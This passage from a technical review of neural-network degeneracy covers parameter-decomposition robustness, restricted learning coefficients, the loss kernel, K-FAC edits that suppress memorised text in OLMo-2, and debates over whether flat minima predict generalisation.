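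Freedom in every combination also lets one merge explanations of different inputs. If one set of subcomponents is enough for one input and another set is enough for a second input, the two sets together should work for both. Without this property, explanations of single inputs may not combine into an explanation of the model.

VPD only partly achieves this. The table shows how far the model's predictions moved, in KL divergence, when an adversary chose which unneeded subcomponents to delete and how much of each to remove.

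| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.8 |
| 160 | 25 |
| 320 | 40 |

A longer search found combinations of supposedly unneeded weights that destroy the model's predictions. Some of this damage is unavoidable, because directions that are near-null individually can have a large effect in a well-chosen combination. Suppose 10,000 unneeded subcomponents each add or subtract 0.001 from the output at random. Together they change the output by about 0.1, but an adversary who deletes only the negative ones leaves a change of about 5.

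The team therefore does not aim for complete robustness. It also makes the adversary use the same deletions across a batch, which prevents the adversary from exploiting noise on a single passage. The failures in the table occurred under this restriction, on 128 passages at once, so such noise is unlikely to explain them fully. How much robustness is enough remains an open question, but the team suggests testing the deletions one plans to make.

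The method also remains sensitive to its settings. The importance penalty and the two learning rates, one for the decomposition and one for the adversary, usually need the most tuning on a new model. The decomposition collapses if the penalty is too strong and keeps too many subcomponents active if it is too weak.

### Learning coefficients for part of the data or the network

Parameter decomposition tries to find a network's parts. If we already know what we want to study, such as an attention head or a type of text, we can measure its degeneracy directly by restricting the learning coefficient. One version computes the loss only on chosen data, and the other varies only chosen weights.

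| Loss computed on | Weights that can move | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks | All four | 1 |
| Task A | All four | ½ |
| Both tasks | c and d | ½ |
| Task A | c and d | 0 |

The last row shows that c and d are irrelevant to task A. In a real network, the estimate on chosen data is harder to interpret because training minimises the average loss over all the data, so the weights are usually not at a minimum of the loss on the chosen data alone. The estimate can then be negative, as it can at any point that is not a minimum.

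In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2025), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues applied these restricted coefficients to a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no fully connected blocks. They computed a coefficient for each head throughout training. Heads with similar roles had similar curves, and the curves moved apart as the heads specialised. By also restricting the data, they could see which kinds of text a head had specialised in.

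Most of the roles were familiar from earlier work, such as that of induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The study also reports a previously unidentified circuit that handles multigrams, or groups of tokens that tend to occur together without being adjacent. It therefore went beyond confirming known results, although only in one very small model. Braun and colleagues speculate that a coefficient restricted to some of the weights could also replace rank as the measure of a component's simplicity, because rank depends on how a network divides a computation between layers.

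### Stages of training

The unrestricted coefficient can also show when a network's structure changes. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tracked it through the training of two small transformers. One was a two-layer language model, and the other learned in-context linear regression, in which the network must predict the next value of an unknown linear function from example points in its input.

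They divided training into stages at the points where the estimated coefficient levelled off, then examined what had changed in each stage. For the language model, they compared its predictions with simple word-frequency statistics and measured where its heads attended. The model first learned which tokens commonly follow which, then learned longer common phrases, and then formed the heads that make up the induction circuit. The regression transformer at first made predictions without using the examples, and later learned to use them. In some of its later stages, the coefficient fell, meaning the network became more degenerate, while the loss still improved slightly.

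Researchers already knew that language models learn common word pairs early and form induction heads later. The new result is that a single coefficient, computed without reference to these behaviours, changed at about the same times as they did. This supports a link between degeneracy and development, but it does not show that one causes the other. Researchers also cannot tell from the coefficient what a network has learned in a stage. They got that information entirely from behavioural tests, which they could choose because they knew what to look for.

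### Comparing inputs by how their losses vary together

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, start from inputs instead of weights and ask which inputs depend on the same ones. They sample many weight settings around the trained network with the method used for learning coefficients, and record the loss on every input at each setting. The loss kernel is the covariance of these losses for each pair of inputs:

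K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)]

Dividing by the two standard deviations turns it into a correlation.

In the two-task network, the loss on task A depends only on a and b, and the loss on task B only on c and d. The sampling probability is therefore the product of a factor for (a, b) and a factor for (c, d), so the two pairs vary independently and the covariance between the two losses is zero. Adam and colleagues prove this for any network in which two tasks use separate weights.

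When two inputs share some weights, their losses are partly correlated. For example, suppose a linear model with two weights fits every input exactly, and independent Gaussian noise of equal size is added to each weight. The squared losses on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have a correlation of 0, while those on (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a correlation of ½.

The first test used a two-layer transformer that adds and divides numbers modulo 97. The covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, those within a task were much larger, and the two tasks formed separate clusters. Problems with a dividend of zero, where the answer is always zero, formed a small cluster of their own. But the two tasks used different tokens for their numbers, so the input alone was enough to separate them. Adam and colleagues say they don't know whether the network uses separate weights for the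 two tasks.

The second test ran Inception-v1, an image classifier, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts that places dogs under mammals and mammals under animals. An image's 30 nearest neighbours shared a branch of this hierarchy with it more often than expected by chance, even after the researchers excluded images of the same class.

Excluding the classifier's last layer made sense because noise there raises or lowers the loss of all images with the same label together. With that layer included, ten sampling steps recovered every label perfectly even in an untrained network. But the broader structure seems to come from training, because it was absent at the start. A split between animals and objects appeared first, followed by finer groups such as dogs.

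In a third test, Adam and colleagues gave 1,000 training images wrong labels, which the network had to memorise. Across the sampled weights, the loss varied about twice as much on these images as on the others (2.14 against 1.11). A random mislabelled image had a higher loss variance than a random normal one with probability 0.96.

None of these tests revealed anything about a network that wasn't already known or built in. The ImageNet test compares its result only with chance, so it doesn't show whether similarities between activations would recover the WordNet hierarchy equally well. Those similarities take far less computation than the ImageNet kernel, which took three hours on four A100 graphics processors. The mislabelling test also doesn't compare the variance with simpler ways of finding bad labels.

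The result also depends on γ, the strength of the pull towards the trained weights. An image's neighbours tended to match it in colour when the pull was weak and in WordNet category when it was strong. The kernel became stable between γ = 900 and γ = 1,500.

The main ImageNet run used γ = 4,000 and nβ = 20, which by the earlier formula for the sampler puts the soft cut-off at a curvature of 4,000/20 = 200. In directions with curvature well below 200, the loss hardly restricts the samples, so they amount to ordinary random noise around the trained weights. It is therefore unclear how much the results depend on the sampled weights having low loss. Comparing them with results from adding plain noise of the same size to the trained weights would test this. The dot product of the two inputs' loss gradients would also be a useful baseline, because the covariance becomes proportional to it as the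 noise shrinks.

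## Removing low-curvature weights from trained models

Directions that matter for only a few inputs have low average curvature, so a count of low-curvature directions over a whole dataset includes both these and directions that matter for no inputs. Deleting them all can show how much a network uses them, and Merullo and colleagues did this in a language model and an image classifier. The language model lost most of the text it had memorised word for word, and some of its ability to do arithmetic and recall less common facts.

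### The edit step by step

The edit applies the K-FAC projection described earlier to the weights themselves, one matrix W at a time, and needs only unlabelled data.

1. Rotate W into the eigenbases of the K-FAC matrices G and A, C = U_GᵀWU_A. Each entry Cᵢⱼ belongs to a pair of eigenvectors, one from each matrix, with eigenvalues γᵢ and αⱼ.
2. Rank the pairs by their curvature γᵢαⱼ, and keep them from the top down until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature.
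3. Set all other entries of C to zero and rotate back.

For example, a 2 by 2 matrix with γ = 4 and 1 and α = 2 and 1 has four pairs, with curvatures 8, 4, 2 and 1, which total 15. If the edit must keep 60% of the total curvature, or 9, the top pair is not enough, so it keeps the top two.

| Curvature γα | Entry of C | Kept | Estimated loss increase if deleted, ½γα·C² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | Yes | 4 |
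| 4 | 2 | Yes | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | No | 25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | No | 0.125 |

Here the edit deletes the pair whose removal would do the most damage. The ranking ignores the size of C, which makes sense for small steps of equal length, but deleting an entry moves it to zero, a distance equal to its size. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, an independent reproduction project, proposes ranking by γα·C² instead, but its description gives no results.

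Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They changed two of the three weight matrices in the fully connected blocks of layers 23 to 25, keeping 60% of the curvature.

### Sharp on one example, flat on average

Earlier work had linked memorisation to high curvature, not low. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, proposed using the curvature of the loss around a training example to measure how strongly a network has memorised it. They took the curvature with respect to the input, not the weights. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that in image generators, too, copied samples have higher curvature than others when memorisation sets in.

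Both findings concern single examples, while K-FAC averages curvature over many. Suppose 1,000 examples share one direction, which has curvature 1 on each of them. Each example also has its own direction, with curvature 10 on that example and zero on the rest.

| | Shared direction | One private direction |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature on an example that uses it | 1 | 10 |
| Average curvature | 1 | 0.01 |
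| Loss increase on an example that uses it, step of length 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Average loss increase for the same step | 0.5 | 0.005 |

On its own example, the private direction has ten times more curvature than the shared direction, but averaged over examples it has 100 times less. Averaging dilutes the curvature of such directions. Merullo and colleagues describe them as largely cancelling in the average, but the Fisher matrix has no negative curvature to cancel the positive curvature.

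The example also shows that the edit relies on memorised examples being a small minority. The 1,000 private directions have a total curvature of 10, against 1 for the shared direction, so keeping 60% of the total curvature would retain 560 of them. Deleting all 1,000 would raise the average loss by 5, ten times as much as deleting the shared direction. If only ten of the 1,000 examples have a private direction, the private total falls to 0.1, and keeping 60% retains only the shared direction. Deleting the ten private directions then raises the loss by 5 on each memorised example but by only 0.05 on average across all 1,000.

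Activations in OLMo-2 fit this account. At the input to the fully connected block in layer 22, the half of the activation eigenvectors with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text. The tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text.

### Effect on memorised text and labels

To test recitation, Merullo and colleagues collected passages from the training data that the model could continue word for word for 48 tokens. They used half to choose settings and half for testing. They also tested the model on famous quotations, which they had not used to choose settings.

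They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet and singular-value truncation. BalancedSubnet is a supervised method that learns which individual weights to switch off to raise the loss on a list of memorised passages while keeping it low on other text. Singular-value truncation uses no data and deletes the weakest singular directions of a weight matrix. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better.

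| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Singular-value truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |

The K-FAC edit carried over to unseen quotations much better than BalancedSubnet did, which suggests that it removes something common to many memorised passages. However, the model also used the deleted weights on ordinary text. The rise in perplexity corresponds to a loss increase of 0.18 per token, and Bushnaq and colleagues considered 0.1 large in their tests on GPT2-small.

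The edit also did not erase all memorized text. In a stress test that shifted the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to remove memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

The comparison with singular-value truncation weakens the case that curvature is essential. In the 7B model, truncation did about as well as the K-FAC edit on both recitation tests and had slightly lower perplexity, though it sometimes produced odd text. The K-FAC edit had a clearer advantage in the 1B version of OLMo-2, where 27.7% of quotations remained after it, compared with 39.6% after truncation.

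It also did better in a vision transformer with 86 million weights. Merullo and colleagues trained this classifier on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the images. It could learn these labels only by memorising them. They then edited the first and last fully connected blocks, keeping 75% of the curvature.

| Vision transformer | Unedited | Singular-value truncation | K-FAC edit |
|---|---|---|---|
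| Random labels reproduced | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| True labels given for the same images | 10.5% | 58.9% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 67.8% | 71.7% |

The edited network usually gave the correct label for images it had learned to mislabel, and it improved on new images. Memorising the wrong labels had therefore hidden some of what the network had learned. A network trained without wrong labels still did better, at 77.2%.

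The edit itself needs no labels, but Merullo and colleagues used known memorised passages to choose where to apply it, searching for the combination of layers and curvature shares that best suppressed them. Goodfire, the company where they did the work, hopes that dataset statistics could eventually replace this search, as it explains in *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*. Until then, someone without examples of memorised text has no tested way to pick the layers.

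### Which abilities survive

The edit affected some abilities far more than others. In the table below, the second column gives the range across tests of each kind, and the last three columns give scores on one test of that kind.

| Ability | Share of original score kept | Example | Unedited | K-FAC edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
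| Questions with a source text | 93–99% | TriviaQA with an article | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Questions from memory | 74–86% | TriviaQA | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Memorised text | 3–16% | Training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |

GSM8K scores are fragile, but that doesn't fully explain the drop here. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) switched off whole groups of components in two other language models, which reduced GSM8K scores to zero in nearly every case, and no other test was as fragile. However, BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than this edit did and lowered the GSM8K score by far fewer points. The edited model's mistakes also suggest a problem with calculation. Asked to add up flocks of 20, 80 and 160 sheep, it wrote out the same reasoning as the original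 model but answered 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or that it may calculate with precise mechanisms that few inputs use. Both would produce low average curvature, so the edit cannot distinguish between them.

Removing these weights also seems to harm recall of rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on company chief executives, among the rarest relations, fell by 78% of its original value. Averaging curvature over inputs would explain this, because few inputs use the directions behind a rare fact.

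### Replications and related tests in 2026

The closest replication is by Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. They computed each layer's Fisher matrix exactly, which rules out the K-FAC approximation as a cause of the effect. Their main network was ResNet-20, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of pure noise with random labels.

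In the first layer, keeping only the 45 or so sharpest directions gave nearly full accuracy on real images but less than 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, keeping more directions raised accuracy on both kinds of image together, so no cut-off separated the two.

The results also depended on the data used to compute the Fisher matrix. In a second experiment, 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong. When Bernstein and colleagues edited all layers at once, the sharpest directions favoured correct labels over memorised wrong ones only if the Fisher matrix was computed on correctly labelled images. With the full training set, this preference disappeared, although some single layers still showed it. In practice, people who want to remove wrong labels often don't know which ones are wrong.

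A third experiment used a small transformer trained to infer linear functions from examples, with a different function for each task. The model had memorised its training tasks, and overtraining had reduced its performance on new ones. Keeping only the sharp directions in the second layer's fully connected block reversed about half of that decline. The same edit in any other part of the network made the model worse on both training and new tasks.

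These experiments also test the idea of private directions. Let cᵢ be the curvature of a direction on example i. The participation ratio

(Σcᵢ)² / (n·Σcᵢ²)

measures what fraction of the n examples contribute to that direction's curvature. In the earlier calculation it is 1 for the shared direction and 0.001 for a private one. In the first layer of ResNet-20, it fell about tenfold from the sharpest directions to the flattest, and noise images contributed mostly to the flat end. With wrong labels there was no such sorting: correctly and wrongly labelled images contributed in the same proportion throughout the spectrum.

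Even the noise images shared some directions with one another. Deleting the nine sharpest directions for a single noise image lowered accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6% on average, but left accuracy on real training images at 100%. Such sharing between memorised examples may help explain why the edit to OLMo-2 worked on quotations it had not been tuned on.

Bernstein and colleagues also solve a linear model that shows how useful features get lost. Its inputs contain r informative features and d random "barcode" features, which identify individual examples but say nothing about new ones. With n noisy training labels, fitting the barcodes adds a test error of

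σ²·d / (n − r − d − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. For n = 1,000, r = 10 and d = 100, this is 0.11σ², and deleting the barcodes removes it. But an edit based on curvature can recognise an informative feature only if its variance exceeds 1 + √(d/(n − r)), or 1.32 here, compared with 1 for each barcode. A weaker feature mixes with the barcodes and disappears with them, however well it predicts the label. When few labels are wrong, deleting nothing gives the lowest error.

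Other work finds memorised text in parts of a model that look redundant by criteria other than curvature. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, searched GPT-2-XL for attention heads that the model did not need for predicting Wikipedia text, and removed 729 of its 1,200 heads.

| GPT-2-XL | Passages recited | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 5,540 | 10.08 |
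| 729 unneeded heads removed | 473 | 9.16 |
| 729 random heads removed | 330 | 146.82 |

Random removal stopped even more recitation, because exact recitation is easy to break. A fall in recitation is therefore weak evidence that an edit removed the parts of the model that store memories. How much else the model can still do is better evidence, but Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured this only on the kind of text they had used to choose the heads. Merullo and colleagues tested many more abilities but did not report a comparison with random deletions.

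Edits can be more targeted when the passages to remove are known. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) selects weights by their influence on memorised passages during training. In each model tested, deleting very few of these weights stopped the model from reciting the passages without raising the loss on other text.

### Adding to low-curvature directions and deleting from them

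Ikram and colleagues used the same kind of K-FAC mask for the opposite purpose, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 new facts while restricting the updates to low-curvature directions. The model's accuracy on these facts in a question-and-answer format rose from 2.1% to 80.5%. Its GSM8K score rose from 73.5% to 76.0%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts reduced it to 50.0%.

This result is compatible with the loss of arithmetic in OLMo-2, because a modest update along a low-curvature direction adds to what the network has stored there, while a deletion removes all of it. New facts can be overwritten just as easily as old ones. When Ikram and colleagues add facts in several batches, they therefore include the curvature from each batch in their K-FAC matrices, so that later updates do not overwrite earlier facts.

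A network can use a direction even when the average curvature along it is low. An average curvature of 0.01 could mean a curvature of 0.01 on every example, or 10 on one example in 1,000 and zero on the rest. Deleting one unit of weight along the direction raises the loss on every example by 0.005 in the first case, and on that one example by 5 in the second. The participation ratio distinguishes the two cases because it is 1 in the first and 0.001 in the second.

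The probe set should therefore include inputs that use any rare skills one wants to keep. If half of the probe inputs used the second direction, its average curvature would be 5 instead of 0.01, and the edit would keep it.

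## Judging whether degeneracy predicts generalisation

Deleting low-curvature weights improved one image classifier on new images, but 10% of its training labels were random. A broader claim is that solutions with more or wider flat directions generalise better (perform better on new data) even when no weights are deleted. If true, this would help explain why networks with more weights than training examples often predict well, although classical theory suggests they should overfit, a puzzle Muta and Imaizumi describe.

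### Three arguments for flat minima

The oldest argument that degeneracy predicts generalisation, made by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997, is about description length. If a weight has curvature h and rounding it may raise the loss by at most ε, the rounding error can be as large as √(2ε/h). Dividing the curvature by four therefore doubles the allowed error and saves one bit. A solution that takes few bits to write down can encode little of what is accidental in the training data. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) reports Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's view that a minimum should also be equally flat for each parameter, because flatness alone does not guarantee a short description.

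The learning coefficient λ quantifies this. For a regular model with d weights trained on n examples, rounding each weight to a grid with spacing of about 1/√n gives a description of length (d/2)·log n. For a singular model, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the leading term of the length as λ·log n. With a million examples, a regular model needs about 10 bits per weight, while a solution with λ = 100 needs about 2,000 bits in total, however many weights it has.

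The second argument is about volume. If one low-loss region is twice as wide as another in each of N directions, its volume is 2^N times as large, so a random search is far more likely to find it. According to the volume hypothesis, most of the parameter settings that fit the training data, measured by volume, also generalise well. In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that the architecture explains generalisation and gradient descent adds little.

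The third argument comes from Bayesian learning, where the probability of a region around a solution is roughly exp(−F), with the free energy

F = nL + λ·log n

Here L is the expected loss at the solution. Suppose solution A's loss is 0.001 higher than solution B's, but its λ is 100 lower. Then A has the lower free energy as long as 0.001n is less than 100·log n.

| Examples n | A's penalty for higher loss | A's saving from lower λ | More probable | A's expected error minus B's |
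|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 921 | A | −0.009 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1,151 | A | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,382 | A | +0.0009 |
| 1,416,000 | 1,416 | 1,416 | Equal | +0.0009 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,612 | B | +0.0010 |

The last column follows from the same formula, because one more example raises the free energy by about L + λ/n, which is the expected loss on that example. A therefore predicts better only up to 100,000 examples. It remains more probable up to about 1.4 million because the free energy adds up the errors on all earlier examples, including the first 100,000, on which B predicted worse.

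*Math for AI safety* states that, for a solution with the lowest possible loss, the expected generalisation error is λ/n plus smaller terms. This error is the KL divergence between the true distribution and a prediction averaged over the whole Bayesian posterior, not the error of one trained network. The conditions for the result include an analytic loss and a model that can represent the true distribution exactly.

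Comparing λ is informative only between solutions with similar loss. A network that outputs zero for every input can be extremely degenerate, and so have a very low λ, while still being useless.

### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* contains the best-known objection. Multiplying the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network by α > 0 and dividing the second by α preserves the function but changes the Hessian from H to DHD, where D is diagonal, with entries 1/α for first-layer weights and α for second-layer weights. If a first-layer weight has curvature 1, setting α = 0.01 raises that curvature to 10,000. Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian therefore has arbitrarily sharp equivalents that generalise exactly as well. In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once.

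Measuring sharpness over a finite distance does not help, because one can shrink the first layer's weights until a step of the chosen length can set them all to zero. The network's output is then constant and the loss is usually high.

Plain volume fails for the opposite reason. In the two-weight network, the weights with a product between 1 − δ and 1 + δ form a strip around the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The strip's area between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = W is 2δ·ln W, which grows without limit as W increases. The paper proves that in two-layer ReLU networks every minimum with nonzero weight matrices lies in a low-loss region of infinite volume, so all these minima are equally flat by this measure.

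The objection means that we can't infer poor generalisation from a sharp minimum. The two could still be correlated among the networks that training finds, because training may never reach the strongly rescaled ones.

### Which replies survive

One reply is to measure steps relative to the size of each weight. Adaptive sharpness does this, and Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, show that the average version is proportional, for small steps, to

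Σᵢ Hᵢᵢwᵢ²

In the two-weight network this equals 2w₁²w₂², which is 2 everywhere on the curve of solutions. Rescaling no longer has any effect.

However, transformers have symmetries besides rescaling, such as the matrix insertions that Zhao and colleagues list for attention heads. The small linear network f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x also allows matrix insertions. If the target is y = x and x² averages 1, its adaptive sharpness is 2(a₁²b₁² + a₂²b₂²).

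| a | b | a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 5) | (6, −1) | 1 | 122 |

All three rows compute the same function, so the original objection applies again to this part of a transformer.

Another measure, relative flatness, multiplies the curvature of the last layer by the size of its weights. In practice, researchers use an upper bound proportional to ‖W‖², where W holds the last layer's weights. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out that adding the same amount to every class's weights changes this bound but not the softmax probabilities. For two classes with weights 1 and −1 on a single feature, ‖W‖² is 2, and adding 10 to both weights raises it to 202. Subtracting the average over classes from the weights before computing the bound removes this problem.

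A more general reply is to treat all weight settings related by a symmetry as one point, and define flatness on the resulting space. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) does this for networks that fit their training data exactly under squared loss. It proves that if a solution is stable under SGD with batch size B and learning rate η, the trace of the Hessian on this space is at most 2B/η. A small trace limits how strongly the output responds to small changes in the training inputs, which limits the error on new data close to the training data.

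This chain of results has two gaps. The SGD in the theorem takes its steps in the reduced space, whereas ordinary SGD depends on how the weights are scaled. The trace also depends on how one measures length in the reduced space, which the symmetries do not determine. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) notes that existing bounds based on the stability of minima cover only a few settings and are still sensitive to rescaling.

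The remaining candidates do not depend on length in weight space. One is the probability that a network with random initial weights computes a given function. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) found that rescaling the weights changed the flatness but not this probability.

| Measure | Rescale a neuron | Insert a matrix in an attention head | Shift all class scores |
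|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Adaptive sharpness | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Exact number of null directions | Same | Same | Same |
| Exact learning coefficient | Same | Same | Same |
| Probability of the function under random weights | Same | Same | Same |

The objection does not apply to the definitions of the last three, but they are hard to measure. Real spectra require a cut-off, sampling gives λ only at a finite tolerance, which is the basis of Vaintrob's objection, and the probability of a function is usually too small to estimate directly. Invariance shows only that a measure is a property of the function or the solution set, so whether the measure predicts generalisation has to be tested empirically.

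### Correlations across trained networks

Early studies supported a link between flat minima and good generalisation. In 2016, Keskar and colleagues found that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse test accuracy. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues found a strong correlation between sharpness and generalisation across many small image classifiers. Dziugaite and colleagues then criticised that study's protocol because averaging over many settings can hide those where a measure fails.

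A made-up example with six networks shows how this can happen.

| Learning rate | Sharpness of three networks | Test error of the same networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10, 11, 12 | 8.2%, 8.0%, 8.1% |
| 0.1 | 1, 2, 3 | 6.1%, 6.3%, 6.2% |

Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 0.6 across all six networks, but −⅓ within the first group and +⅓ within the second. The learning rate affects both measures, and sharpness adds no consistent information once the learning rate is known.

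Andriushchenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. They compared models with the same architecture and training set, using several versions of adaptive sharpness measured on the same training examples for each model. For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Across the whole study, which also covered smaller image classifiers and fine-tuned image and language models, sharpness tracked settings such as the learning rate, and those settings helped generalisation in some experiments and harmed it in others.

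These results count against adaptive sharpness as a general predictor, but they do not test the learning coefficient. Many of the models were transformers, where adaptive sharpness still depends on the arbitrary choice of matrices inside each attention head.

### Flatter solutions that generalise worse

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, compared networks trained on different fractions of MNIST, including 1%, 10% and 100%. They measured all the networks on the loss from one small training set. To estimate the volume around a network, they moved its weights in 500 random directions until the loss reached 0.1.

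The networks trained on the least data had the largest volumes and the worst test accuracy. Those trained on more data also fitted the small dataset, but occupied much smaller regions. The result was the same on CIFAR-10. The solutions with the best test accuracy were therefore sharp on the small dataset's loss, and training on that dataset did not find them.

A second experiment gave the opposite relation. Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images to the training set, which produced networks that fitted the original images but generalised badly. These networks had smaller volumes than normally trained ones, and in most cases this held even when the added images amounted to only about 3% of the original set. Volume also correlated with test accuracy across batch sizes on a fixed dataset.

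Both findings make sense if volume measures simplicity. Memorising wrong labels and learning from more correct data both make a solution more complex, but only learning from correct data makes it more accurate. The free energy has separate terms for accuracy and complexity, and a flatness measure captures only complexity.

The volume estimates are rough. Volume in N dimensions grows as the Nth power of the radius, so in a network with 100,000 weights, increasing the radius by 1% multiplies the volume by about 10⁴³². A few unusually flat directions can therefore dominate an estimate. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) use gradient information to find such directions more often, because the basic method often gives only a lower bound. They measure volume under the distribution of initial weights, which keeps it finite.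 In a language model, this volume shrank during training, so a better checkpoint can have a smaller volume.

### Would random search do as well as training?

The volume hypothesis also predicts that networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data will generalise about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein tested this in 2024 by guessing weights until the network fitted up to 32 examples, and the resulting networks generalised worse than those trained with SGD. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used more data and a different method, and found that random solutions often generalised as well as trained ones or better.

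In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) propose that the amount of data explains the disagreement. They used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1 and estimated how many of these networks reach each combination of training and test accuracy. To do this, they ran a random walk through the networks and kept lowering the chance of revisiting common combinations until the walk visited all combinations about equally often. They then calculated the counts from how much they had lowered each chance. The table shows their base model, which has about 76,000 weights.

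| Dataset | Training images | Typical random solution | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

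Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the amount of data grows. The gap in accuracy does shrink, but any gap must shrink as both methods approach 100%. The last column therefore compares error rates. By this measure, the advantage still shrinks on Fashion-MNIST but grows on MNIST, where random solutions make 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600.

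The random solutions still support part of the hypothesis. With 600 digits they reach 75% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, so most of the networks that fit the data generalise to some extent. Gradient descent improves accuracy further, and volume does not explain that improvement.

Architecture also matters. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove that random guessing in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of deep networks, generalises better as depth increases, but not as width increases.

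### Changing flatness directly

To test whether flatness affects generalisation, researchers can change flatness during training and check whether generalisation changes too. Grokking is a useful setting for this, because a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to generalise. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) describes a 2025 grokking experiment in which Han and colleagues pushed networks away from flat solutions, which greatly delayed generalisation. They concluded that flatness may be necessary for generalisation.

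Their penalty used the relative-flatness bound that changes when the class weights are shifted. Opazo made pairs of networks with identical predictions but shifted class weights, and applied one training step with the penalty to each. In 45 tests, large shifts made the paired networks' predictions diverge, while the centred version of the penalty kept them together. In longer runs on CIFAR-10, the penalties substantially suppressed generalisation, which later recovered. The evidence that they delayed generalisation specifically after memorisation was less consistent. The penalties clearly affect learning, but one cannot attribute the whole effect to the flatness of the function's solution.

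Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tried the reverse intervention with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM steers training towards flatter regions by computing each gradient at a point where the loss is higher, a distance ρ from the current weights. Harwani trained small transformers on addition modulo 97 or 113, using 30% of the possible sums. None of the 180 runs with SAM but no weight decay generalised, while 99% of the 200 runs with weight decay did, whether or not they used SAM. The next table gives averages for a one-layer transformer and addition modulo 113.

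| Training | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.0021 | 31% |
| SAM alone, ρ = 0.01 | 0.0007 | 31% |
| Weight decay alone | 0.055 | 100% |

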